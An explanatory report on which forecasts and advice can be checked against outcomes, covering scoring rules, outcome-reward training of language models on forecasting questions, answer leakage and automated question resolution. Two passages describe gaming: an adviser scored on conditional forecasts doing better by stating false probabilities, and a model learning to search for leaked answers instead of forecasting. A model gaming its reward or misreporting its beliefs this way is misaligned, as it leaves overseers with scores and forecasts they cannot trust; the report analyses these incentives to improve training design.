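# Which kinds of questions and advice eventually resolve

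## What it means for a question or a piece of advice to resolve

A forecast is a claim about something not yet known, such as tomorrow's weather. People can grade a forecast or a piece of advice by reading it and judging how good it seems, or by waiting to see what happens. Meteorologists have long graded forecasts the second way, and AI developers now use the same kind of score to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. This method works only if the outcome arrives, someone records it, and it shows whether the answer was good. Many questions fail at least one of these conditions.

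Suppose a shop manager asks an adviser four questions. Will it rain tomorrow? If we cut the price, will sales rise? Will this country have nuclear weapons in 25 years? Should I leave my job?

A question *resolves* when an outcome occurs that someone can check against the forecast. The rain question resolves overnight. The price question may never resolve, because the shop may keep the old price. If the shop cuts the price and sales rise, a holiday weekend might have caused the rise, and nobody will see what sales would have been at the old price. That unseen result is a *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what would have happened under the choice that was not made. The nuclear question will probably get a clear answer, but some 25 years too late to correct the adviser. In the job question, the manager will see how only one of the two choices turns out, and may still be unsure ten years later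 whether it was the better one.

### Writing a question so that it can resolve

Even the rain question can't be scored until it specifies where the rain must fall, how much, and between which hours. The *resolution criteria* are the written rule that determines which observation, from which source and by which date, settles the question. For rain, they might require at least 0.2 millimetres at the city airport's gauge in the 24 hours from midnight. The *FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, describes such criteria as "akin to a legal contract", since two forecasters who read them differently are in effect answering different questions, and one of them will get a bad score through no fault in the forecast.

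The *horizon* is the time between giving an answer and learning the outcome. It is often uncertain. Metaculus, for example, lists a resolution date for each question but says that the date is often a guess.

Metaculus marks a question "Ambiguous" when no one can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording or an assumption behind it has failed. In both cases the question is cancelled and the forecaster gets no score, so this report uses *annulled* for both.

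### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

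Squaring the gap looks like an arbitrary choice, but it has a useful effect. Suppose the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster says p. Over many such days the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q, so forecasters get the lowest average score by reporting the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, one who says 90% averages 0.25, and one who claims certainty averages 0.30. The other term, q(1 − q), is there because the event is unpredictable, and no forecaster can remove it.

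If the gap were not squared, the forecaster would score best by claiming certainty. On those same days, an honest forecast of 70% leaves an average unsquared gap of 0.42, while a claim of certainty leaves 0.30.

Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster expects the best score by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general form, in which S(P, Q) is the reward that a forecaster who believes Q expects from announcing P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is strictly proper.

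### From a score to a training signal

An *outcome reward* is a training signal computed from what happened rather than from a person's opinion of the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a model reason its way to a probability eight times for each question. In one version of the experiment, each attempt's reward was −(p − y)², the negative of the Brier score, where p is the model's probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure then compared each reward with the group's average. Suppose a group had four attempts, giving 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with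 an average of about −0.25, so training makes the reasoning behind the 70% and 90% answers more likely and the reasoning behind the 20% answer less likely. If the event doesn't happen, the reasoning behind the 20% and 50% answers becomes more likely instead. The procedure can't compute these rewards until someone knows whether the event happened.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) train a model to forecast events that had already resolved when training began. The model sees only text dated before a cutoff, while a separate model reads later news and records what happened. The researchers therefore didn't have to wait for the questions to resolve, even though their horizons ran from 7 to 90 days. On 965 questions kept back for testing, training improved the model's average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Others train live, as in *FutureWorld* (2026), where rewards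 arrive as each day's events resolve.

Hiding later news shortens the wait for an answer only when the event is already over, so it doesn't help with a question about 2051. A 25-year question written in 2001 now has an answer, but if a model was trained on text from the years since, that text probably included the answer.

### How advice differs from a forecast

Events can show whether a forecast was right. A recommendation such as "Leave your job" implies forecasts about at least two options, leaving and staying, and a judgement of which result is better. Della Penna (2026) similarly says in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a paper on how to pay advisers, that an adviser's report may mix conditional predictions, causal claims, proposed actions and evidence, and that its worth depends on what the person asking wants to achieve.

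Some advice requires little more than a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, contrasts carrying an umbrella with paying for a rain dance. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which a forecast can't establish. The paper's worked example, hip and knee replacement, resembles the umbrella decision. The surgery brings months of pain and disability before it brings relief, so it makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to benefit. Of the 98,090 American Medicare patients in the sample, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after the operation. Advice against operating on the frailest patients therefore rests largely on a forecast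 that resolves within a year.

The manager wants to know how the price cut affects sales. This is a different question from whether sales will go up, since they could rise without the cut.

Even advice about carrying an umbrella depends on a judgement of better and worse. If someone counts carrying it as one unit of nuisance and a soaking as five, it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. For someone who minds a soaking half as much, the threshold is 40%. If the chance of rain is 30%, it is right to advise the first person to take an umbrella and the second to leave it at home. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the *quality* of a forecast, which is how well it matches what was later observed, from its *value*, which is how much it benefits the people who act on it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's view that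 forecasts acquire value only by influencing decisions. The Brier score measures quality, but a reward for advice would have to measure value, which requires someone to specify first what counts as a benefit.

When people act on advice, scoring it can also reward dishonesty. Suppose an adviser believes that a shop's sales have a 60% chance of rising after a price cut and a 5% chance of rising without one, and that the shop will choose whichever option has the higher stated chance. If the adviser is honest, the shop cuts the price, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead says 4% for the cut and 5% for the old price, the shop keeps the old price, and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 0.05. Lower Brier scores are better, so the adviser does far better by lying, and the false 4% is never tested because the cut never happens. *General Truthfulness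 Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states formally that an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer secures honesty in this situation, because only one decision goes ahead and so only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome. The repairs that Della Penna lists include choosing the action partly at random, but few shops would set prices that way to keep an adviser honest.

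### Six tests

How far a forecast or a piece of advice resolves depends on six things.

1. Is the question precise?
2. If it has a condition, does the condition occur?
3. How long is the wait?
4. Does anyone record the outcome?
5. Does one outcome say much about the quality of the answer?
6. Is there an agreed standard for calling the outcome good?

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI training can master, lists comparable conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, each solution can be checked within seconds, many can be checked at once, the checks have little noise, and better answers can be ranked above worse ones. According to the essay, the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how well the task meets these conditions. Most of its examples are puzzles, mathematics and code, which a computer can check. Questions about the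 wider world bring other problems, such as a condition that never occurs or an outcome that nobody records. Checking within seconds is also not strictly necessary for training, since the forecasting models above learned from events that took weeks to unfold.

*Precision* depends partly on the writer's effort. "Have nuclear weapons" could mean having a tested bomb or an assembled but untested one, and "in 25 years" could mean on that date or at any time before it. A careful writer can specify which meaning is intended. "Should I leave my job?" is harder to make precise because it names no event.

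The *condition* matters for *conditional questions*, which have the form "if A happens, will B happen?" Metaculus asks these in pairs. For example, one question might be whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and the other whether it will rain tomorrow if today stays dry. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the second question and doesn't score any forecasts on it.

An outcome can also happen without leaving a usable *record*. Metaculus once asked what a ransomware kit, a package of software for extortion, would cost on average in 2022. The answer was to come from a yearly Microsoft report, but that year's edition left out the figure, and a search for another source found nothing, even though criminals still paid for the kits. People who build training sets tend to remove such questions beforehand, which makes the problem hard to see. Turtel and colleagues excluded every example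 they could not resolve unambiguously, so their results describe only the questions that remained.

The test that people most easily forget is whether *one outcome is strong evidence* about the answer. A dry day does not show that a 70% forecast of rain was wrong, because about three in ten days with a sound 70% forecast will be dry. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate. If one forecaster rightly says 70% and a rival says 60%, the rival gets the better Brier score on every dry day. It takes roughly 340 independent questions before the better forecaster's average lead is twice its standard error.

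Two experiments suggest that this luck slows training, but that enough questions can outweigh it. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage, and replaced it with 0 or 100 by a weighted coin flip. A small model trained on the true answers got about 75% of them right. When trained on the coin flips, it averaged about 65% after 512 examples, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for laying out its answer properly. Levy acknowledged in an October 2026 note that the training method rescaled rewards in a way that other researchers have since found to harm calibration, which weakens the result. Turtel and colleagues omitted that rescaling, used about 7,000 questions, and got a clear improvement from single outcomes.

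In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning in 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Attempts with faulty reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without a detected fault. They infer that outcomes cannot reveal errors of reasoning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 30 questions, because a modest advantage for sound reasoning would be hard to detect in so small a sample. They instead rewarded the model using a checklist of good research practice, which doesn't require waiting for questions to resolve, though they still needed resolved questions to show that this worked.

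The *agreed standard* for a question about rain is simply the gauge. To judge a recommendation, people need to agree on what they were hoping for, and sometimes on how long to wait. The verification essay gives the example of a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to assess. Most people would at least accept health as the measure of a diet, but the manager who changes jobs might gain money and lose friends, and people may disagree about which matters more.

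| Test | Rain tomorrow | Sales after a price cut | Nuclear weapons in 25 years | Leaving a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise question | Yes, once it names a gauge | Yes, once it names a product and a period | Yes, with a definition of "have" | No event named |
| Condition occurs | No condition | Only if the shop cuts | No condition | For one option only |
| Wait | A day | Weeks | Up to 25 years | Years, with no natural end |
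| Outcome on record | Yes | In the shop's accounts | Probably, unless the weapons are secret | Mostly in the person's memory |
| One outcome informative | A little, but similar days are plentiful | A little, since other causes move sales | Very little, and similar cases are few | Very little, and the choice may come once |
| Agreed standard | Yes | Yes for sales, less so for the business as a whole | Yes for the forecast | No |

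A question or piece of advice can resolve only partly, and the time it takes can vary. Parts of the job question do resolve: within a year the manager will know the new salary, and within two or three whether the new employer is still in business. These are *substitute measures*, which can be observed early and stand in for an outcome that comes late or never. How quickly the nuclear question resolves can depend on the answer. If it asks about any time before 2052, a test explosion in the third year settles it as a yes, but a no can't be confirmed until the period ends. A resolved question can also reopen. Metaculus allows an election question to resolve when the result is first called, so that forecasters get their scores promptly, and to resolve again if the final count disagrees.

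## Events that resolve the next day: training a model on daily forecasts

Questions about the next day's events come closest to passing all six tests. The wait is a day, the wording can be exact, and a public website usually posts the result. *FutureWorld*, the live training system mentioned above, is built around such questions. About a third of them still had no usable answer when the system checked.

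### A day in FutureWorld

Each day a program collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April be between 84 and 85°F?" A language model then removes questions that nobody could settle objectively, that are hardly worth predicting, or that touch on sensitive subjects. During a one-week count, an average of about 2,047 questions a day passed this filter.

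Templates tend to produce near-copies, such as a separate question for each temperature range. To reduce these, the program sorts the questions by subject, groups those with similar meanings and draws one from each group. The remaining 500 questions are spread more evenly across subjects than the original pool.

At 20:00 the model starts forecasting. It makes four separate attempts at each question, and in each attempt it must search the web at least once and finish with a probability. The system stores the searches, reasoning and forecast from every attempt. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes and gives each stored attempt a reward, again the negative of the Brier score, −(p − y)².

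An attempt that ends without a valid probability scores −1, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong. The training procedure then compares the four attempts at each question as usual. Because the model chooses its own search terms, training can change how it searches as well as how it weighs what it finds.

The researchers trained three small open models, with three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), for eight days and saved a copy after each day. They then gave each untrained model and its eight copies the same 500 questions on the same day, because some days are easier to predict than others. Accuracy generally rose from copy to copy, and the Brier score improved. So did *calibration error*, the average gap between the probabilities a model states and how often the events happen. The researchers plotted these gains but didn't list the numbers.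 After training, the models did better in most subject areas, so the improvement doesn't come from one easy topic such as the weather.

### The questions that got no answer

Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If that rate held for all eight days of training, each model learned from about 2,570 of 4,000 questions.

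Some answers are missing because the system looks only once, and the researchers acknowledge that some would have turned up on later days. In a separate daily test of forecasting systems, they look up results two days after asking the questions, so more of them resolve. Other answers are probably missing because events were postponed or the program failed to read a web page. Most of these questions probably had nothing wrong with their wording, unlike many of the annulled questions discussed later under three-month forecasts.

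Delay alone should be fairly easy to fix. The system already stores each attempt, so it could keep checking for a week and fill in late rewards as they arrive. But a late reward would apply to an attempt by a slightly older version of the model, so it would be a less exact guide to improving the current one.

Discarding questions wastes effort, but it could also teach the model something false, and the researchers did not test for this. Suppose the true chance of a yes is q. Let a be the chance that a yes gets recorded on time, and b the chance that a no does. Among the questions that remain, the share of yeses is

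qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

This equals q when a and b are the same, so losing a third of the questions at random wastes data but doesn't bias the forecasts. But suppose q is 40%, and 90% of yeses arrive on time but only 50% of noes. The system then loses 34% of its questions, close to FutureWorld's actual rate, and about 55% of the remaining ones are yeses. A proper scoring rule will reward the model for predicting 55% when the true chance is 40%. A test that drops late answers in the same way won't reveal the error, because its questions have the same bias.

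How much this happens depends on the kind of question. A weather station publishes the day's temperature whether or not it falls between 84 and 85°F, so a and b should be nearly equal. The daily test also includes a question about whether Donald Trump will visit North Korea by the end of April. A visit would make headlines at once, while a no requires someone to conclude that nothing happened. The bias is probably small for temperatures and prices, and could be larger for announcements and visits. Researchers could check this by looking up the discarded questions a month later and comparing their share of yeses with that of the questions the system kept.

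### Training on questions that have already resolved

Researchers who use past questions avoid even FutureWorld's one-day wait, so they can train in one run and repeat the experiment with different settings.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 110,000 questions, each with news headlines. About 10,000 were real questions from Polymarket and the rest were synthetic. Combining seven of the model's forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.193, statistically level with that of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model.

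Turtel and colleagues describe a different run from the one above in the January 2026 version of *Future-as-Label*. A program wrote 5,120 training questions from news articles, again with a cutoff date for each. On 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family, about seven times as large but without this training, scored 0.211.

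In both projects, the models were given evidence gathered before training began, so they learned to weigh evidence but not to find it. Two systems from October 2026 learned both skills. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model search the web, read pages and pull price data for 2,113 past Polymarket questions. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only 1,028 Polymarket events but had the model forecast most of them on several dates, searching only news available by each date. This produced 3,965 training tasks, because one outcome could be used to grade several forecasts.

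| Work | Size of model | Training questions | Brier score after training | Comparison on the same test | Score for equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14 billion parameters | 110,000 | 0.193 | About level with o1 | 0.25 |
| Turtel and colleagues, January 2026 | 32 billion | 5,120 | 0.179 | 0.247 before training | 0.25 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion, 3 billion active at a time | 2,113 | 0.254 | 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.25 |
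| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion, 12 billion active at a time | 1,028 | 0.626 | 0.731 before training | 0.771 |

The scores in different rows are not comparable, because each team tested on different questions. The last row also uses a different scale. Many of its questions have more than two options, and the score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for all of them. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the result, so a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.18 instead of 0.09 if it rains. The final column shows the score for giving every option the same probability.

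By that measure, Afifi and colleagues' result is weak. Their trained model finished ahead of four leading commercial models, but its score of 0.254 is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.002, which the researchers call a near-tie. They made the questions hard by keeping only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market's forecasts scored 0.189, so better forecasts were possible. Training had a clearer effect on other measures. The model submitted forecasts on nearly all questions, up from 79% before training, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

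The model trained by Ye and colleagues also remained less accurate than the market. Training raised the probability it typically assigned to the actual outcome from about half of the market's to about two-thirds.

### How answers leak

A model forecasting a past event may come across the answer, which can't happen with a live event because the answer doesn't exist yet. This *answer leakage* inflates test scores. It does more damage in training, because an attempt that happens to find the answer earns a nearly perfect reward, and the model learns to look for answers instead of forecasting.

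One way the answers can leak is through the text that the model first learned from. To prevent this, Turtel and colleagues used events that resolved after their model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which that text ends. Ye and colleagues used events from after the model's public release, which is safer because it doesn't rely on knowing exactly what text went into the model. The untrained model in *Future-as-Label* scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, barely better than a constant 50%, so it showed little sign of having memorised the answers.

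The answer can also leak through web searches for evidence. A page published before the event may have been updated since, and an undated page may mention the result. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed search results dated after the cutoff and lines that mentioned later facts, and had another language model judge whether each remaining result revealed the answer.

Strict filtering can also leave the model with little to read. One of their published examples asks, as of 11 June 2026, whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, one of them a Wikipedia article about the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018. The little it had left included an article from August 2024, nearly two years out of date. The model gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place,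 so its Brier score was an excellent 0.04. In training, that score would have rewarded the model for reasoning from outdated news.

Market prices raise a related problem because a price is somebody else's forecast, and often a good one. When Afifi and colleagues let models see prices, every model moved towards the market's forecast and none reliably beat it. Hiding the prices worsened the commercial models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any effect of training that the researchers measured. *FutureWorld* lets its models use betting and prediction-market sites, so some of its gains could come from learning to look up the odds. Its researchers list the influence of these sites as an open problem.

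### What training improves

Ye and colleagues tested separately how well their model found evidence and how well it turned that evidence into a probability. They took the articles the model had collected before and after training and gave each set to several models that could not search. All of these models did better with the articles collected after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the Brier score. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from how the model set its probabilities.

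Even with no articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by 0.035, so part of that gain did not come from reading. The model had presumably learned better starting assumptions, such as how often questions of this kind resolve yes and how cautious to be. Those assumptions are useful, but they suit the mix of questions in the training set and could mislead on a different mix.

The rescaling that cast doubt on Levy's result divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group of attempts. Ye and colleagues showed that, with large groups, this is like training towards false probabilities. Each outcome's false probability is its true probability divided by the spread of scores when that outcome occurs, scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

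Suppose the true chance of rain is 70% and the model's attempts cluster closely around 70%. If it rains, a small change in the forecast changes the reward at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it stays dry, the rate is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The spreads are in the same proportion, so the model is pulled towards

(0.7 / 0.6) / (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4) ≈ 0.84

The honest forecast is 70%, but training now pushes the model towards 84%. Once the model moves there, the two spreads become more unequal and the target rises further. In the experiments, rescaling made forecasts too extreme and worsened their scores, though the models picked the right outcome about as often as before. The Brier score is still proper. The problem comes from how the training procedure uses it, and dropping the division fixes this.

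### Where the questions come from

All these training sets depend on other people publishing either questions with their answers or enough news to write both. In the set built by Afifi and colleagues, 40% of the questions concern politics and 34% cryptocurrency or finance, and the rest cover weather, technology and other subjects. The researchers also required at least $5,000 of trading on each question, so the model trained only on questions that attracted betting. *Future-as-Label* draws on news reports, which disproportionately cover politics, the economy and company decisions.

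*FutureWorld* gives similar examples, including the temperature in Dallas, a Japanese football match, the price of pigs in China and which words Google will use on its next earnings call. Balancing the subjects changes how many questions each one contributes, but it can't add a subject that none of the 72 websites covers. No public page will show whether the shop manager's price cut raised sales, or whether leaving the job was a good idea.

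### Whether the skill carries over

Several experiments tested models on questions unlike those they were trained on. The *FutureWorld* models trained only on yes-or-no questions, yet all three also improved on a test with multiple-choice and numerical questions. In *Future-as-Label*, a model trained on machine-written questions improved more on human-written ones from Metaculus (by 0.068) than on new machine-written ones (by 0.045). Ye and colleagues' model improved from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate collection of forecasting questions.

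Transfer can also fail. OpenForecaster, a method by Chandak and colleagues (2025), trains models on questions written from news, with evidence retrieved in advance. Ye and colleagues applied it to the model they had used for their own method. The score on FutureX improved from 0.612 to 0.583, but the score on their main test worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. After training, the model searched and read less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on ready-made evidence had not taught it to gather its own. Their run used a different model from the original work, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenForecaster performs in its own setting.

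There is less evidence for longer horizons. Ye and colleagues compared training on several dates per event with training on a single date. Using several dates improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome, and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. This suggests that outcome rewards can improve forecasts made weeks in advance, but the model had trained on early dates as well as late ones. None of these experiments trained a model on next-day questions alone and then tested it on questions months or years away. The discussion of forecasts to 2100 considers whether short-range skill carries over in people.

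Skill learned from daily forecasts may not fully carry over to longer ones. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature or pig price depends mostly on finding the latest figure and knowing how much it usually moves in a day, while forecasting several years ahead depends more on how often large changes happen and what could cause them. Caution about uncertain evidence may help with both, but a habit of assuming that tomorrow will resemble today could make the longer forecasts worse.

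Leakage also limits training directly on questions that take a long time to resolve. The outcome has to come after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the effective horizon can't exceed the time that has passed since then. Ye and colleagues used a model released in July 2025 and training dates that ran to the end of February 2026, so their horizon was limited to about seven months. For a model with a 2025 cutoff, a five-year forecast can't provide a reward until 2030.

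## Questions about the next three months, and those that fail to resolve

A question that can take three months to resolve, instead of a day, can cover a court ruling, a drug approval or a ceasefire. Few such questions fit a template, so someone has to write each one and later find out what happened. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models for both tasks in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their company, FutureSearch, produced 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, nearly all about events between 15 October and 31 December, and resolved them in January 2026.

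### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The process started from about 2,000 news articles and 500 notes on the long-term revenue of large American companies. For each of these 2,500 texts, an AI agent with web access proposed up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in all. It needed the web because models without it had produced outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would happen by the end of 2025 when it had already been moved to 2026. Another agent then rewrote each question, adding definitions, dates and a source for the answer.

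Three more agents judged the rewritten questions, and a question had to get the top rating from all of them. The *quality* filter tested whether more research and better judgement should lead to a better forecast. A coin toss fails this test because research can't help. The *ambiguity* filter tested whether informed readers would agree on the answer once they saw the source. The *resolvability* filter tested whether an AI agent would be able to find the answer more than 95% of the time. If a question named a source, the agent had to open it and check that it contained the right kind of figure.

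Another agent forecast each question so that the researchers could drop any with a probability below 2% or above 98%, but there were so few of these that they kept them. Finally, a program grouped questions with similar meanings, and a model removed true duplicates from each group. About 11% of the drafts remained.

A question could fail these filters and still matter a lot. It might depend on a figure due out in February, or on a word that two sensible readers would understand differently. The rewriting agent was also told to put quality ahead of faithfulness to the original question, and to aim for answers that a person could verify in about ten minutes. The filters therefore favor questions that can be settled, and the surviving questions are not a representative sample of what people want to know. The choice of seeds also narrowed the set. Regulation and policy make up 22.5% of it, and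 none of its twelve topics concerns private life. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) similarly excludes questions that resolved ambiguously or subjectively from its test set of 2,256 Metaculus questions.

### What a precise question leaves out

Suppose the parent of a baby too young for the measles vaccine asks whether measles is getting out of control. One question in the FutureSearch set is whether the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by the end of that year. The table shows one way to turn the parent's question into that one.

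| Step | Question | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The worry | Is measles getting out of control? | Nothing, but no observation could settle it |
| Choose an event | Will measles spread widely in the United States in 2025? | The risk in the parent's own town, and what to do about the baby |
| Choose a measure | Will there be many reported cases? | How ill people became, and cases that nobody reported |
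| Choose a source and a date | Will the CDC's count for 2025 be high on 31 December? | Cases that reach the CDC later |
| Choose a threshold | Will that count reach 2,000? | The difference between 900 cases and 1,999 |

Each step makes the question easier to resolve and less useful to the parent. The threshold may have little to do with the parent's worry. The rewriting agent had instructions to set thresholds where the outcome was most uncertain, ideally where a sensible forecast would fall between 30% and 70%. Such thresholds test forecasters well, but the baby's safety doesn't change at the 2,000th case. A parent who would act only on an outbreak nearby learns very little from the answer.

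The agent's instructions recommend such substitutions. Instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, they suggest asking whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is easier to define than "war". But a blockade might amount to war without any missiles, and an exchange of missiles might end the same day. To get back to the original question, a forecaster has to combine three judgements:

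P(war) = P(missiles) × P(war if missiles) + P(no missiles) × P(war if no missiles)

Suppose the missile question has a 10% chance of resolving yes, and the chance of war is 70% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. The overall chance of war is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 9%. Resolving the missile question tests only the 10% estimate, so a forecaster could score well on missiles for years while being badly wrong about how missiles relate to war.

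### Why some questions still failed

To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and found that three needed to be annulled. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figure needed for the other two. The resolvability filter was meant to check sources, so it should have caught those two.

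From these three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the system's questions need annulling. They began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the sample, so the estimate is 4/102. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

This compares with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. The rate for automatically written questions is probably lower, because a true rate of 8% would produce three or fewer failures in a sample of 100 only about 4% of the time. But the comparison is uneven because some Metaculus questions run for years, which gives their assumptions more time to break down.

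Many of the failures Metaculus describes are problems of wording. A question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" failed because researchers define ignition in different ways. Another asked whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by January 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the criteria did not properly cover. If Russia had ordered no mobilisation, the question would have resolved without trouble.

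Outside forecasters rated 149 of the FutureSearch questions. They accepted 75.2%, judged 16.8% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The rejection rate is about twice the estimated annulment rate, possibly because a flaw in the wording leads to annulment only if events expose it.

Some questions can realistically resolve as yes but not as no. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023. A news report could have established a yes, but a no would have required an enormous search, so Metaculus annulled the question. It says such questions should be annulled even if the event happens. Otherwise they would count only when the answer was yes, and forecasters would score best by answering 100% whatever they believed.

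### Resolving questions automatically

Checking an answer by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with help from AI. At that rate, checking the full set of 1,499 would take about 325 hours, and the 110,000 training questions that Turtel and colleagues used in 2025 would take nearly 24,000, or about twelve years of full-time work. Training on that scale requires an automatic resolver or outcomes that someone else has already recorded.

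Bosse and colleagues had three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro look up each answer. The three disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 then settled. The system made four errors in the hand-checked sample. It recorded one no as a yes and one yes as a no, and it answered two questions that it should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

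The resolver annulled only five of the 1,499 questions, all through the tiebreaker. Based on the hand-checked rate, about 45 to 60 should have been annulled. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed that source. FutureWorld discards a question when it can't find an answer, but this system gave most of its unanswerable questions a yes or a no. Anyone who trained on the set could not tell those answers from real ones.

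Confirming that something did *not* happen is especially hard, and about 71% of the questions resolved as no. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so a lack of news is good evidence that it didn't. It is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury didn't add five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because they relied on the lack of search results. A reliable answer required searching the Treasury's database, which most current agents struggle to do.

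Most of the recorded answers still appear to be sound. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on the full set, against 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forecaster who put a 29% chance on every question, matching the overall yes rate, would have scored about 0.207. If the answers were mostly noise, stronger models would not have had such a clear advantage.

### Public events with contested meanings

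Sometimes everyone can see what happened and people still disagree about the answer. On prediction markets, the answer decides who gets paid. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found formal disputes over 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket contracts, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.15% for contracts that relied on a sports official and 1.64% for those about whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word.

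Only 0.4% of the Polymarket contracts in the wider sample ended without a clear yes or no, compared with 8% of questions on Metaculus. This is probably because many of the contracts in the sample concern simple matters, such as match scores or the price of bitcoin over 15 minutes, and because Polymarket usually settles doubtful cases that Metaculus would annul. A low annulment rate can therefore mean either that the questions were clear or that someone ruled on the unclear ones.

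In January 2026, American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and President Trump announced that the United States would run the country. Polymarket had contracts on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. According to Quartz, the rules required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Polymarket ruled that a mission to capture Maduro did not qualify, and that Trump's remark alone did not change this. Bettors quoted in SAN's *What's an invasion?* called the decision absurd. Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?* shows that the contract with a 31 January deadline later closed at 0%.

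The bettors and Polymarket agreed that the raid had happened. The contract even defined "invade" to prevent arguments about the word. But the definition depended on the operation's purpose, so people argued about that.

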